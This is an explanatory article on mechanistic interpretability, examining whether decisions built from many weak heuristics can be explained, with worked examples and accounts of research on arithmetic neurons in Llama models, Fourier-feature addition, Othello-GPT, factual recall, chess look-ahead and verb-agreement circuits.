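# Decisions Made by Many Weak Heuristics, and Whether Reasons Can Be Given for Them

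## What does it mean for a decision to come from many weak heuristics?

A decision comes from many weak heuristics when a large number of simple rules each count slightly towards one outcome or another, and their combined effect determines the outcome. Each heuristic responds to one pattern in the input, such as a number within a certain range or a letter that mentions a previous employer. The rules act in parallel, and none decides the outcome alone. A doctor's impression of a patient may form in a similar way, from colour, posture, tone of voice and a dozen other cues.

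The idea is prominent today largely because of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in this field often look for the part of a network that produces an answer and find many small influences instead. For instance, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. This makes decisions harder to explain, because people usually ask for one reason, or two or three, and a decision produced by several hundred small influences may have no explanation that short.

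### How an output can be a sum of pushes

A language model takes in text and gives a score, called a logit, to every item in its vocabulary (words, fragments of words, numbers) that could come next. According to the programming blog Made of Bugs, the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, so the item with the highest logit is also the most probable continuation.

Between the text and the scores lie many layers of computation, and most of the layers' units are neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low for others. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, a list of numbers that the activation multiplies, so an inactive neuron adds almost nothing and a very active one adds a lot. The neurons of one layer together produce

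output of the layer = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where a is a neuron's activation and v its output vector. The layer then adds this output to a running total that passes through the whole model, the residual stream. Every other component does the same, and the state of the stream at any point is therefore a sum of separate pieces, each of which, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) stresses, an analyst can examine on its own.

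The model computes the logits by applying a linear operation to the final running total. Applying that operation to each component's output separately and adding the results would give the same logits. The logit of any word is therefore a sum of one number per component, called the component's contribution, which is positive if the component raises the logit and negative if it lowers it. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2, and its output vector adds 0.05 to the logit of "158" per unit of activation, its contribution to "158" is 0.10.

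The split is slightly inexact because the model rescales the running total just before the final reading, and the scale depends on everything in that total. Analysts handle this approximately by fixing the scale at its value on that input, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains. The split can be exact in models that output a single score, such as the reward models that grade another model's answers during training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, tests the library's code by checking that the contributions plus one constant equal the score to the last digit the computer stores.

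*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) shows how such a sum can produce an answer. It examines how a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components raised the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others raised the logits of countries in general, including Italy and Spain, whatever the building. Italy belongs to both groups and came out ahead, although most of the mechanisms could not have produced the answer alone. Newer work still adds up contributions in this way. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the model preferred one candidate output to another by 4.31 logits, and the contributions summed to within 0.04 of that.

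A component's contribution describes one run of the model, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the component had behaved differently. It also leaves out indirect effects. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that reading a component's output straight into logits captures its direct effect but misses its effects through later layers. To study what contributions leave out, researchers intervene on the model. In an ablation, they switch a component off, or replace its output with its average over many inputs, and run the model again to see what changes. Using the average keeps the component's usual level of output and removes only what it conveyed about this particular input. Both versions can mislead, because a model with a missing or altered part may enter states that never occurred in training and behave oddly for that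 reason alone.

### An applicant and 24 considerations

A smaller example makes it easier to see the difference between contributing to an outcome and deciding it. Suppose an employer scores considerations about each applicant, adds up the scores, and invites anyone whose total is above zero to an interview. One applicant has fourteen considerations in her favour, including two years in a similar job, a clear covering letter and a warm reference. Each adds 0.15, or 2.10 in all. Ten considerations count against her, such as a gap between jobs and no experience with the firm's software. Each subtracts 0.17, or 1.70 in all. Her total is +0.40, so the employer invites her.

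Now take favourable considerations away and leave everything else as it was.

| Favourable considerations removed | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | +0.40 | interview |
| any one | +0.25 | interview |
| any two | +0.10 | interview |
| any three | −0.05 | no interview |

A decisive factor is one whose removal alone would have changed the decision. None of the fourteen favourable considerations is decisive, and neither is any pair, but any three together are. Since all fourteen have the same weight, there are 364 such trios. Any of them could answer the question of which considerations got the applicant her interview, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one over another.

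"Removed" here means set to zero. Replacing each consideration with its average value would give a different count. If half of all applicants had each favourable consideration, its average contribution would be 0.075, so each replacement would lower the applicant's score by only 0.075. Reversing the decision would then take six replacements instead of three removals. Anyone who reads that a factor "made no difference" in an ablation needs to know what the experimenters replaced it with.

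The simplest test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test, oddly, none of the fourteen considerations caused the invitation. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses the same problem in elections. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote caused the win. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if it would have been critical under some contingency, in this case if five of the other voters had switched to Mr G. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the factor critical. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, and each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1.

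For the interview, N is 2, because removing two favourable considerations makes each of the remaining ones critical. Each of the fourteen therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. This measures how close each consideration came to making the difference. It is not a share of the credit, since the fourteen degrees add up to more than four and a half. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person acting, both of which seem to them necessary for moral questions, so "responsibility" here is causal and implies no moral judgment of anyone.

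### Redundancy, close calls and considerations without a neuron of their own

The applicant's case is one of redundancy, because many small pushes led to the decision and no single one was needed. Two other situations also involve many small pushes and are easy to confuse with redundancy.

One such situation is a close call, where losing a single consideration can change the decision. Suppose a second applicant has the same ten objections but only twelve of the favourable considerations. His total is 1.80 minus 1.70, or +0.10, so he too gets an interview. Without any one of the twelve, his total would be −0.05 and he would not. Each of the twelve is therefore decisive, whereas none of the first applicant's was. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's chapter, *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, opens with a real example. Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied at 669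 votes each for a council seat in Walton, Kentucky. Ten minutes before the polls closed, McDonald's wife had rung to say that she had not had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have settled the election, as would the vote of any other supporter who stayed at home. The two applicants show that each part of the case for a decision matters less to the outcome as the case gets stronger, a pattern that the ordinary idea of a deciding factor obscures.

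The remaining situation appears only when one looks inside the system that makes the decision. Imagine a third applicant with the same ten objections and only one thing in her favour, a licence that the law requires for the job. A neural network does the scoring, and it represents the licence as a pattern across 300 neurons, each of which adds 0.007. The sum is again 2.10 and the total again +0.40. Switching off any one neuron leaves +0.393, and reversing the decision would require switching off 58 of them. The decision still has a single decisive factor that is easy to name, the licence, without which the total would be −1.70. Someone who looked only at the individual neurons would see a highly redundant decision instead.

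Networks do seem to store things in this way. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. They describe the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (roughly, neurons) as long as each feature is rarely active. A feature then corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to any one neuron. Sharkey and colleagues also think "feature" still lacks a satisfactory definition, so the explanation is more a working assumption than a settled fact.

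The number of units involved in a decision is a poor guide to the number of considerations behind it. An experimenter who switches off one unit at a time will see no effect in either the first applicant's case or the third's. To tell the two cases apart, she has to remove groups of units together and ask whether a group corresponds to anything she can name. Mixtures are also possible, such as fourteen separate considerations that each span a few hundred neurons.

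### Causes, reasons, and reasons that someone can state

In everyday speech, "reason" can mean either what caused something or what counts in its favour. Philosophers distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons that explain it, and places between them the reasons in light of which the person acted.

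A causal explanation describes what brought a decision about, whether or not that supports the decision. If a manager refuses a request for leave because she slept badly, her bad night explains the refusal but does nothing to support it. It might serve as an excuse, but someone who offers an excuse admits that the decision was wrong and asks for leniency.

A justifying reason is a consideration that makes a decision right or acceptable, whether or not it caused the decision. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The company's interests would then fully explain why she introduced the tax without justifying it, and the effect on children may still justify the tax even though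 it played no part in her decision.

Most justifying reasons do not settle a question by themselves. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone present is a reason not to. Philosophers call these contributory or "pro tanto" ("to that extent") reasons, because they count for or against something without being conclusive. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, deny that such reasons combine by simple addition, the way the pluses and minuses do in the interview example. A long commute counts against an office job but hardly at all against the same job done from home. The interview example excludes this kind of variation by giving every consideration a fixed weight, so it does not settle whether reasons add.

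A statable reason is one that somebody can put into words short enough for another person to understand, check and dispute. "I am hoovering now because I won't have time tonight" is a statable reason, because a neighbour can ask about the evening's plans or reply that the floor looked clean yesterday. A woman who recognises an old friend's voice on the telephone is usually right, but she usually can't give a reason of this kind.

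The first of three questions about such a decision is what caused it, which we can answer by measurement. If a network made the decision, we can measure contributions and run ablations. In the interview example, the 24 numbers are a complete answer.

A causal explanation of the decision doesn't settle whether there were reasons for it. Suppose one of the fourteen favourable considerations is that the applicant shares a surname with the head of department. It adds 0.15, as the warm reference does, and belongs in the causal explanation just as much, but it is not a reason to interview anyone. It wasn't decisive either. Without it the total would have been +0.25, so the employer could truthfully say that the applicant would have been interviewed anyway. Since the arithmetic doesn't distinguish the surname from the reference, someone has to judge which considerations ought to count.

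The remaining question is whether anyone can tell the person concerned the reasons. A letter could list all twenty-four entries in half a page, but one that mentioned only four would leave out most of what produced the result. If each entry were instead a pattern over several hundred neurons that nobody had yet named, the total would still be +0.40, with the same causes, but the employer would have nothing to write in the letter.

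## How does a language model subtract without following a procedure?

A child who subtracts 68 from 226 on paper works from right to left, borrows twice and gets 158. The same steps work for numbers of any length. A lookup table could also give the answer, but it would need 45,451 entries to cover every subtraction with whole numbers up to 300 and no negative results. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described in October 2024 falls between the two, because each rule covers many problems, as a procedure does, but the model has to learn many separate rules.

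The researchers examined four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of the detail concerns Llama3-8B and one running example, the prompt "226 - 68 =". Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, the unit of text a model handles, so it receives 226 as one symbol, with no separate digits to borrow between. The researchers gave the model no worked examples. They kept only prompts it answered correctly, because they wanted to find the mechanism behind right answers.

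### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

Besides neurons, the model has attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. To find out which components matter for arithmetic, the researchers used activation patching, which inserts part of one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the output of every component.
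2. Run it on "226 - 68 =", but overwrite the output of one component, at one position in the text, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and how far the probability of 38, the answer to the other prompt, rises.

If P is a probability before the overwriting and P* the probability after it, the effect of the component is

effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

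Suppose that overwriting the output of one attention head lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The rise is 2 times the original probability of 38, and the fall is 0.5 times the new probability of 158. The effect is the average of these two numbers, 1.25. A component that plays no part in the calculation would score about zero. Unlike ablation, patching gives the component an output that it produces for another arithmetic problem.

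Few attention heads had much effect, but most of the layers of neurons did. Three heads each have the same role in all four arithmetic operations. One copies information about the first number to the position of the equals sign, and the other two do the same for the operator and the second number. Before this, neurons in the first layer add details to each number. One neuron is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Later layers of neurons process the combined information at the equals sign.

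To check that these parts were enough, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts. Circuit faithfulness was 0.96 on average across the four operations, and 0.98 for subtraction. They calculated it from a score, the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any answer:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

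This score gives partial credit. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score is 0.95, even though the model would answer wrongly. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore does not mean that 96 out of 100 answers stay correct.

The next step was to find where the answer first appears. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's internal state, for every layer and every position in the text. Each probe had to pick the right answer from 1,000 numbers. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The subtraction circuit has no attention heads after that layer, so the neurons must write the answer.

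The researchers then patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation across sixteen layers. So few are enough because the researchers held the other neurons at their average, and the variation in those neurons from one sum to the next evidently matters little. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation are unique to it, so subtraction has a circuit that is partly its own.

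### What a single neuron contributes

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 - 68 =", it makes 158 and nearby numbers more likely. A neuron in layer 29 is active when the result is a multiple of 8 and favours 192, 384 and 288. It contributes little here because 158 is not a multiple of 8. Another neuron, in layer 30, is active when the two numbers are equal and favours 0.

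A neuron can detect that 226 minus 68 lies between 150 and 180 before the model has the exact answer, because the rough size of a difference depends only on the rough sizes of the two numbers. Rounding to 230 minus 70 is enough to find this range. Similarly, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of 226 and 68.

Neurons like these are direct heuristics, since they respond to a combination of the two numbers and raise the logits of results that fit. Indirect heuristics respond to only one of the numbers. A neuron in layer 16, for example, is active in additions when one of the numbers is below roughly 100, and the tokens whose logits it raises most (922, 169, 322) have no visible connection to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information for later layers to use.

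Three made-up heuristics show how the pushes could single out one number. Suppose that one adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to the logits of numbers that end in 8, and the third adds 1 to the logits of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Then 158 gains 3, and every other number gains at most 2. For example, 168 meets only the first two conditions, and 151 meets only the first and third. No single heuristic picks out 158, and whether any of them is a reason for answering 158 is a separate question.

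To classify the neurons, the researchers looked through activation patterns and listed the types of heuristic they found: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. An automatic procedure then compared each neuron with each heuristic. It recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and, for direct heuristics, multiplied each activation by the weight that the neuron's output gives to the correct result. If a heuristic should apply to 5,000 pairs, for example, the procedure took the 5,000 pairs with the neuron's highest values and counted how many of them were pairs the heuristic should apply to. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match.

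This method matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation with at least one heuristic, but the standard was fairly loose. A neuron can miss up to 40% of the pairs its label covers, it can carry several labels, and the list includes many ranges, remainders and patterns. The researchers set the 60% threshold by estimating false matches by hand, because nobody knows the true labels. A label is best taken as an approximate description of a neuron.

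### Removing the heuristics

Matching neurons to heuristics shows only that the neurons fire in recognisable patterns. To test whether these patterns affect the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. They tested the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not, all of them previously answered correctly. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the prompts to which the heuristic applied, and by less on the others.

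So most answers stayed correct when an entire type of heuristic was removed. The researchers give two explanations. Some neurons do not fire for every prompt that their label covers, so removing them does not affect the answers to those prompts. Each prompt also draws on several unrelated heuristics, so the rest still make the right answer more likely. This is the same redundancy as in the case of the applicant who had fourteen points in her favour.

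If redundancy is the explanation, removing several of a prompt's heuristics together should do much more damage than removing one. To test this, the researchers used only the two numbers and the correct result to predict which heuristics should apply to each prompt. They switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics, then compared this with switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell far more when the neurons came from heuristics that applied. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

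This test is the strongest evidence in the study, because the labels had to predict which neurons a particular sum would need, and arbitrary labels would have failed. It doesn't show that the neurons work independently, though, because a more organised mechanism could also pass it.

### Wrong answers and training history

Llama3-8B correctly answers 96% of the subtractions in the study's range. To examine the model's errors across the four arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 wrongly answered ones. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the wrongly answered prompts, which suggests that the errors don't come from too few heuristics applying. However, the heuristic neurons' combined effect raised the logit of the correct answer slightly more on the prompts the model got right. A weaker combined effect is only a plausible explanation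 of the errors, because the difference was slight and each sample had just 50 prompts.

The researchers also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism during training. They studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The earliest snapshot with good arithmetic performance comes from step 23,000 of 143,000, and the finished model's heuristics appeared gradually from there. At each stage, neurons that kept their role to the end accounted on average for 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. Targeted removal of heuristic neurons ruined accuracy at every stage, including the earliest, so the researchers found no sign of a different method that the heuristics later replaced.

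This history is limited evidence about subtraction, because the fully trained Pythia-6.9B answers only 4% of the subtractions correctly. GPT-J answers 9% correctly. The researchers analysed only correct answers, so their account of subtraction in these two models covers a small minority of cases. The evidence about subtraction comes mainly from the two Llama models.

### How far the finding carries

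Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their study. People chose the categories, so the heuristics may reflect what people find recognisable more than how the model divides up the problem. The models they studied also process each number as a single token, and a model that processes 226 as three digits could more easily learn something like written subtraction.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied much the same method to three Llama-3 models. They gave each model the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of neurons that were important in all three formats. Keeping only about 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, provided the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged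 performance.

Another experiment used problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. This fits the earlier finding that wrong answers come from heuristics that contribute too weakly, not from missing heuristics. But late neurons in a successful run already carry the right answer, so copying their activations would correct many errors whatever their cause.

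Only 23.5% of the common subtraction neurons received the same heuristic family in all three formats, and the average across operations was 30.6%. Because a neuron can belong to several families, Naganna and colleagues also measured partial overlap, which averaged 0.75 between pairs of formats. They conclude that the neurons keep consistent roles. The evidence that the model reuses neurons across formats is stronger than the evidence for any particular description of what each one does.

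Nikankin and colleagues also left out subtractions with negative answers. According to *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), models that must subtract a larger number from a smaller one often give the right size but omit the minus sign, as if 68 − 226 were 158. Yet probes could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states whether the answer should be negative, so the information was present but often did not reach the output.

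*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models that add several numbers and write the sum one digit at a time. The models' internal states group by the next digit and, within each group, by the carry from the column to its right. The school method also tracks carries, so the single-token limit may matter a good deal. However, states that group by carry do not by themselves show that the model adds column by column.

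### The rival account: numbers as positions on dials

Other work describes the same kind of arithmetic with Fourier features, which represent a number by its position on a set of dials. For example, 8, 108 and 158 share a position on a dial with ten marks, and all even numbers share one on a dial with two. A dial with T marks has period T, and the position of a number n on it is the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T).

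Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained the older model GPT-2-XL further on addition until it was 99.7% accurate. When it added 15 and 93, some components favoured all numbers near 108, a pattern with a long period. Others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8, which are patterns with short periods. When the researchers filtered the long periods out of the outputs of both the neurons and the attention heads, accuracy fell to 5.9%. When they filtered out the short periods instead, it fell to 27.1%. Removing long periods from the neuron layers produced answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit, while removing short periods from the attention heads produced answers that missed by less than 6.

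A small calculation shows how dials can identify 158. Each candidate number gets one score per dial, equal to the cosine of its angular distance from 158 on that dial, and its total is the sum of these scores, weighted equally.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 158 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
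| 168 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 258 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods rule out 157, and the period of 100 counts weakly against 168. None of these periods distinguishes 158 from 258, so the model needs some other information about overall size.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number on several dials and along a straight line that tracks its size, which together form a helix. It proposes that the models add by turning the dials, a method it calls the Clock algorithm. Subtraction would turn them back. To compute 226 − 68, the ten-mark dial would start at 6 and go back 68 marks to 8, the last digit of 158.

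Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing a model's internal state for the first number with the state the helix predicted, then measuring how much of the correct answer's logit this restored. For addition in GPT-J, the predicted state restored 7.21 and the true state restored 8.34. For subtraction the figures were 7.05 and 7.45, but they only tested subtracting 23 from numbers between 23 and 99. In integer division and two other tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same state. They also say that they could not isolate the step that combines two dials into one, and that the Clock may be one of several methods.

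The heuristic and Fourier accounts overlap. A heuristic for results between 150 and 180 plays the same role as a Fourier feature with a long period, and a heuristic for remainders after division by 5 could be based on a feature with period 5. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved but regard them as part of a larger mechanism. Some of their neurons support this view, such as a multiplication neuron that is active for multiples of 13, which is not among the periods in the Fourier accounts. The accounts differ on whether the neurons are a loose collection of rules or parts of one operation that applies to every pair of numbers.

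Later work suggests that addition is more organised than the word "bag" implies. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's position on a dial with that period. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

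The model uses the same neurons for "six months after August", where it first computes 14 and then converts it to February. When the researchers inserted that 14 into an ordinary addition, the probability of 114 also rose, as expected if the long periods were missing.

Even here, each group settles only one aspect of the sum, and the groups act in parallel to produce the answer. Feucht and colleagues add that the groups are few and regular. They did not study subtraction or include questions such as which month comes four months before July, so we don't yet know how neatly the 3,200 subtraction neurons would sort into dials.

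## Do language models in general work this way?

Nobody knows whether language models in general decide by adding up many weak heuristics. Arithmetic is a narrow skill, and the neurons behind it may be organised differently from the rest of a model. Researchers have also studied board games, factual recall and grammar, and found that some networks combine many partial rules, while others depend heavily on a few components with distinct functions.

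The main experiments in these studies use small open language models, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on short tasks, nearly all of which end in one word or one move. The results don't show whether the largest commercial systems decide this way, or what those systems can do. The studies also leave out models that write pages of reasoning before answering, where influence on the answer can spread over the text as well as over the network's parts.

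### Othello-GPT and its local rules

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters built like a language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it only to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

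OthelloGPT tracks the state of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes can tell from the network's middle layers, with more than 99% accuracy, whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Changing the internal state along the directions that the probes use also changes the predicted moves. It remained unclear how the network works out the state of the board and how it gets from there to the legal moves.

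Four researchers concluded in a 2024 interim report that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. According to one rule, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule amounts to a guess that the move has just captured a row of discs. It doesn't depend on whose discs were there before, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

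The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if the board contains one of 1,036 patterns, each made up of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. In layers 4 to 6, the researchers found neurons that detect about three quarters of these patterns almost without error. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average.

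The researchers' best guess was a bag of heuristics, but they said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm as well. This caveat is serious because one sentence is enough to define all 1,036 patterns. A program that applied that sentence to each square in turn would look like an algorithm, but if it ran all its checks at once, as an eight-layer network more or less has to, it would look like many unrelated local checks. The many pattern neurons are therefore weak evidence against a compact rule. The A4 rule is better evidence for heuristics, since an exact method would not make that mistake even when run in parallel.

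Singh and colleagues tested the neurons more systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then chose two patterns that each make a move to the same square legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched one of them.

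For squares away from the centre, when the chosen pattern made the move legal, its logit fell by 1.85 and it lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions. When the other pattern made it legal, its logit fell by 0.68 and it lost that much probability in 8% of positions. The trees had evidently identified relevant neurons. But the move usually kept more than 10% of its probability, and the network still almost always ranked legal moves above illegal ones. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that they missed.

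Jim Maar reported a less favourable result in a 2025 LessWrong forum post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. Maar matched neurons to rules about which discs a move turns over. For each move, he kept the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their averages. If the neurons carried out the rules, the network should still have turned over the right discs. It did no better than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where the rules matched so many neurons that he left a large number unchanged.

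Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but he tested only one family of rules and warns that his code may contain a bug. The result isn't evidence for a single algorithm either, because a rule might be spread over several neurons and he matched each neuron separately. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own method assumes the single neuron is the right unit of analysis.

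*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This fits a collection of rules that are usually right, but it could also come from a network carrying out an exact method imprecisely.

Training data matters too. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a version of the network trained on real championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, that version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. It probably relied more on the sequences it had seen than on the position.

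### Partial mechanisms that add up to a fact

Factual recall is closer to what people use language models for. The work by Chughtai and colleagues on Pythia-2.8b, which dates from 2024, found that the model names the Colosseum's country by adding up separate contributions. They identified four kinds of mechanism. For the prompt "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", these work as follows:

- Subject heads are attention heads that read the name and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as "basketball" and "NBA". They do this whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".
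- Relation heads read "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of many sports, including tennis and golf, with no special preference for basketball.
- Mixed heads read both parts of the prompt. They raise many sports but favour the right one.
- Layers of neurons also raise many sports, again without favouring basketball.

The researchers split each head's contribution by the words it came from. They called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the name as from the rest of the question, and a relation head if the reverse was true. When they patched the most important relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads work the same way whoever the prompt is about.

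Chughtai and colleagues explain the general idea with a toy problem, deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The answer is "yes" if the score is above 1.5. This rule always gives the right answer, though neither component could do so alone. For example, 12 scores 2 and passes, while 9 and 10 each score 1 and fail.

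The toy problem shows that an output can be exact and have few causes even when it is a sum of individually insufficient contributions. Both components are decisive for 12, and anyone could state them as reasons. Factual recall in Pythia-2.8b lies somewhere between this case and the subtraction circuit with its 3,200 neurons. It has a few kinds of mechanism, each of which may involve several components.

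The evidence is limited. The researchers wrote a small set of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely continuations, although it was usually the most likely. They found similar mechanisms in other models of the period, but early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They also speculate that models tend to add up several shallow circuits because this takes fewer successive steps. This would be hardest to do in problems where one step depends on the result of another.

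### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess tactics are a problem of this kind, since a sacrifice makes sense only because of what follows it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its search program, examining only the network that proposes a move in a single pass. The network has 109 million parameters. It is not a language model, but it has a similar architecture and processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes words.

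In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network relied only on how the current position looks, h4 should matter little to its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then copied Leela's internal state from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

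In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the network's log odds for the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Log odds are the logarithm of the move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. Excluding the square the researchers had altered and the square of the first move, the largest effect from patching any other square averaged 0.55.

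They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Deleting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This did much more damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 links together. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

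Here a specific future move plays a large part in the choice, and a chess player could give it as a reason by saying that the rook will mate on h4. However, Jenner and colleagues selected positions in which look-ahead was likely. They kept only the 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that human players judge many positions without calculating. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. A network could easily use look-ahead for sacrifices and a bag of heuristics for quiet positions.

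### Grammar, capitals and small circuits

Newer work on language models has found smaller circuits than the one for subtraction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". In other sentences, the noun nearest the verb could lead the model to the wrong form. The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and ranked neurons by how much they contributed to it.

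A neuron's score was the change in its activation between the singular and the plural sentence, multiplied by how sensitive the logit difference was to that activation. If the activation is 1 after "The secretary" and 3 after "The secretaries", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit difference, the neuron scores 0.4. When the researchers held the other neurons at their average activations, about 200 top-ranked neurons reproduced almost the whole preference. Switching off only those 200 removed almost all of it, so the rest of the model could do little to replace them.

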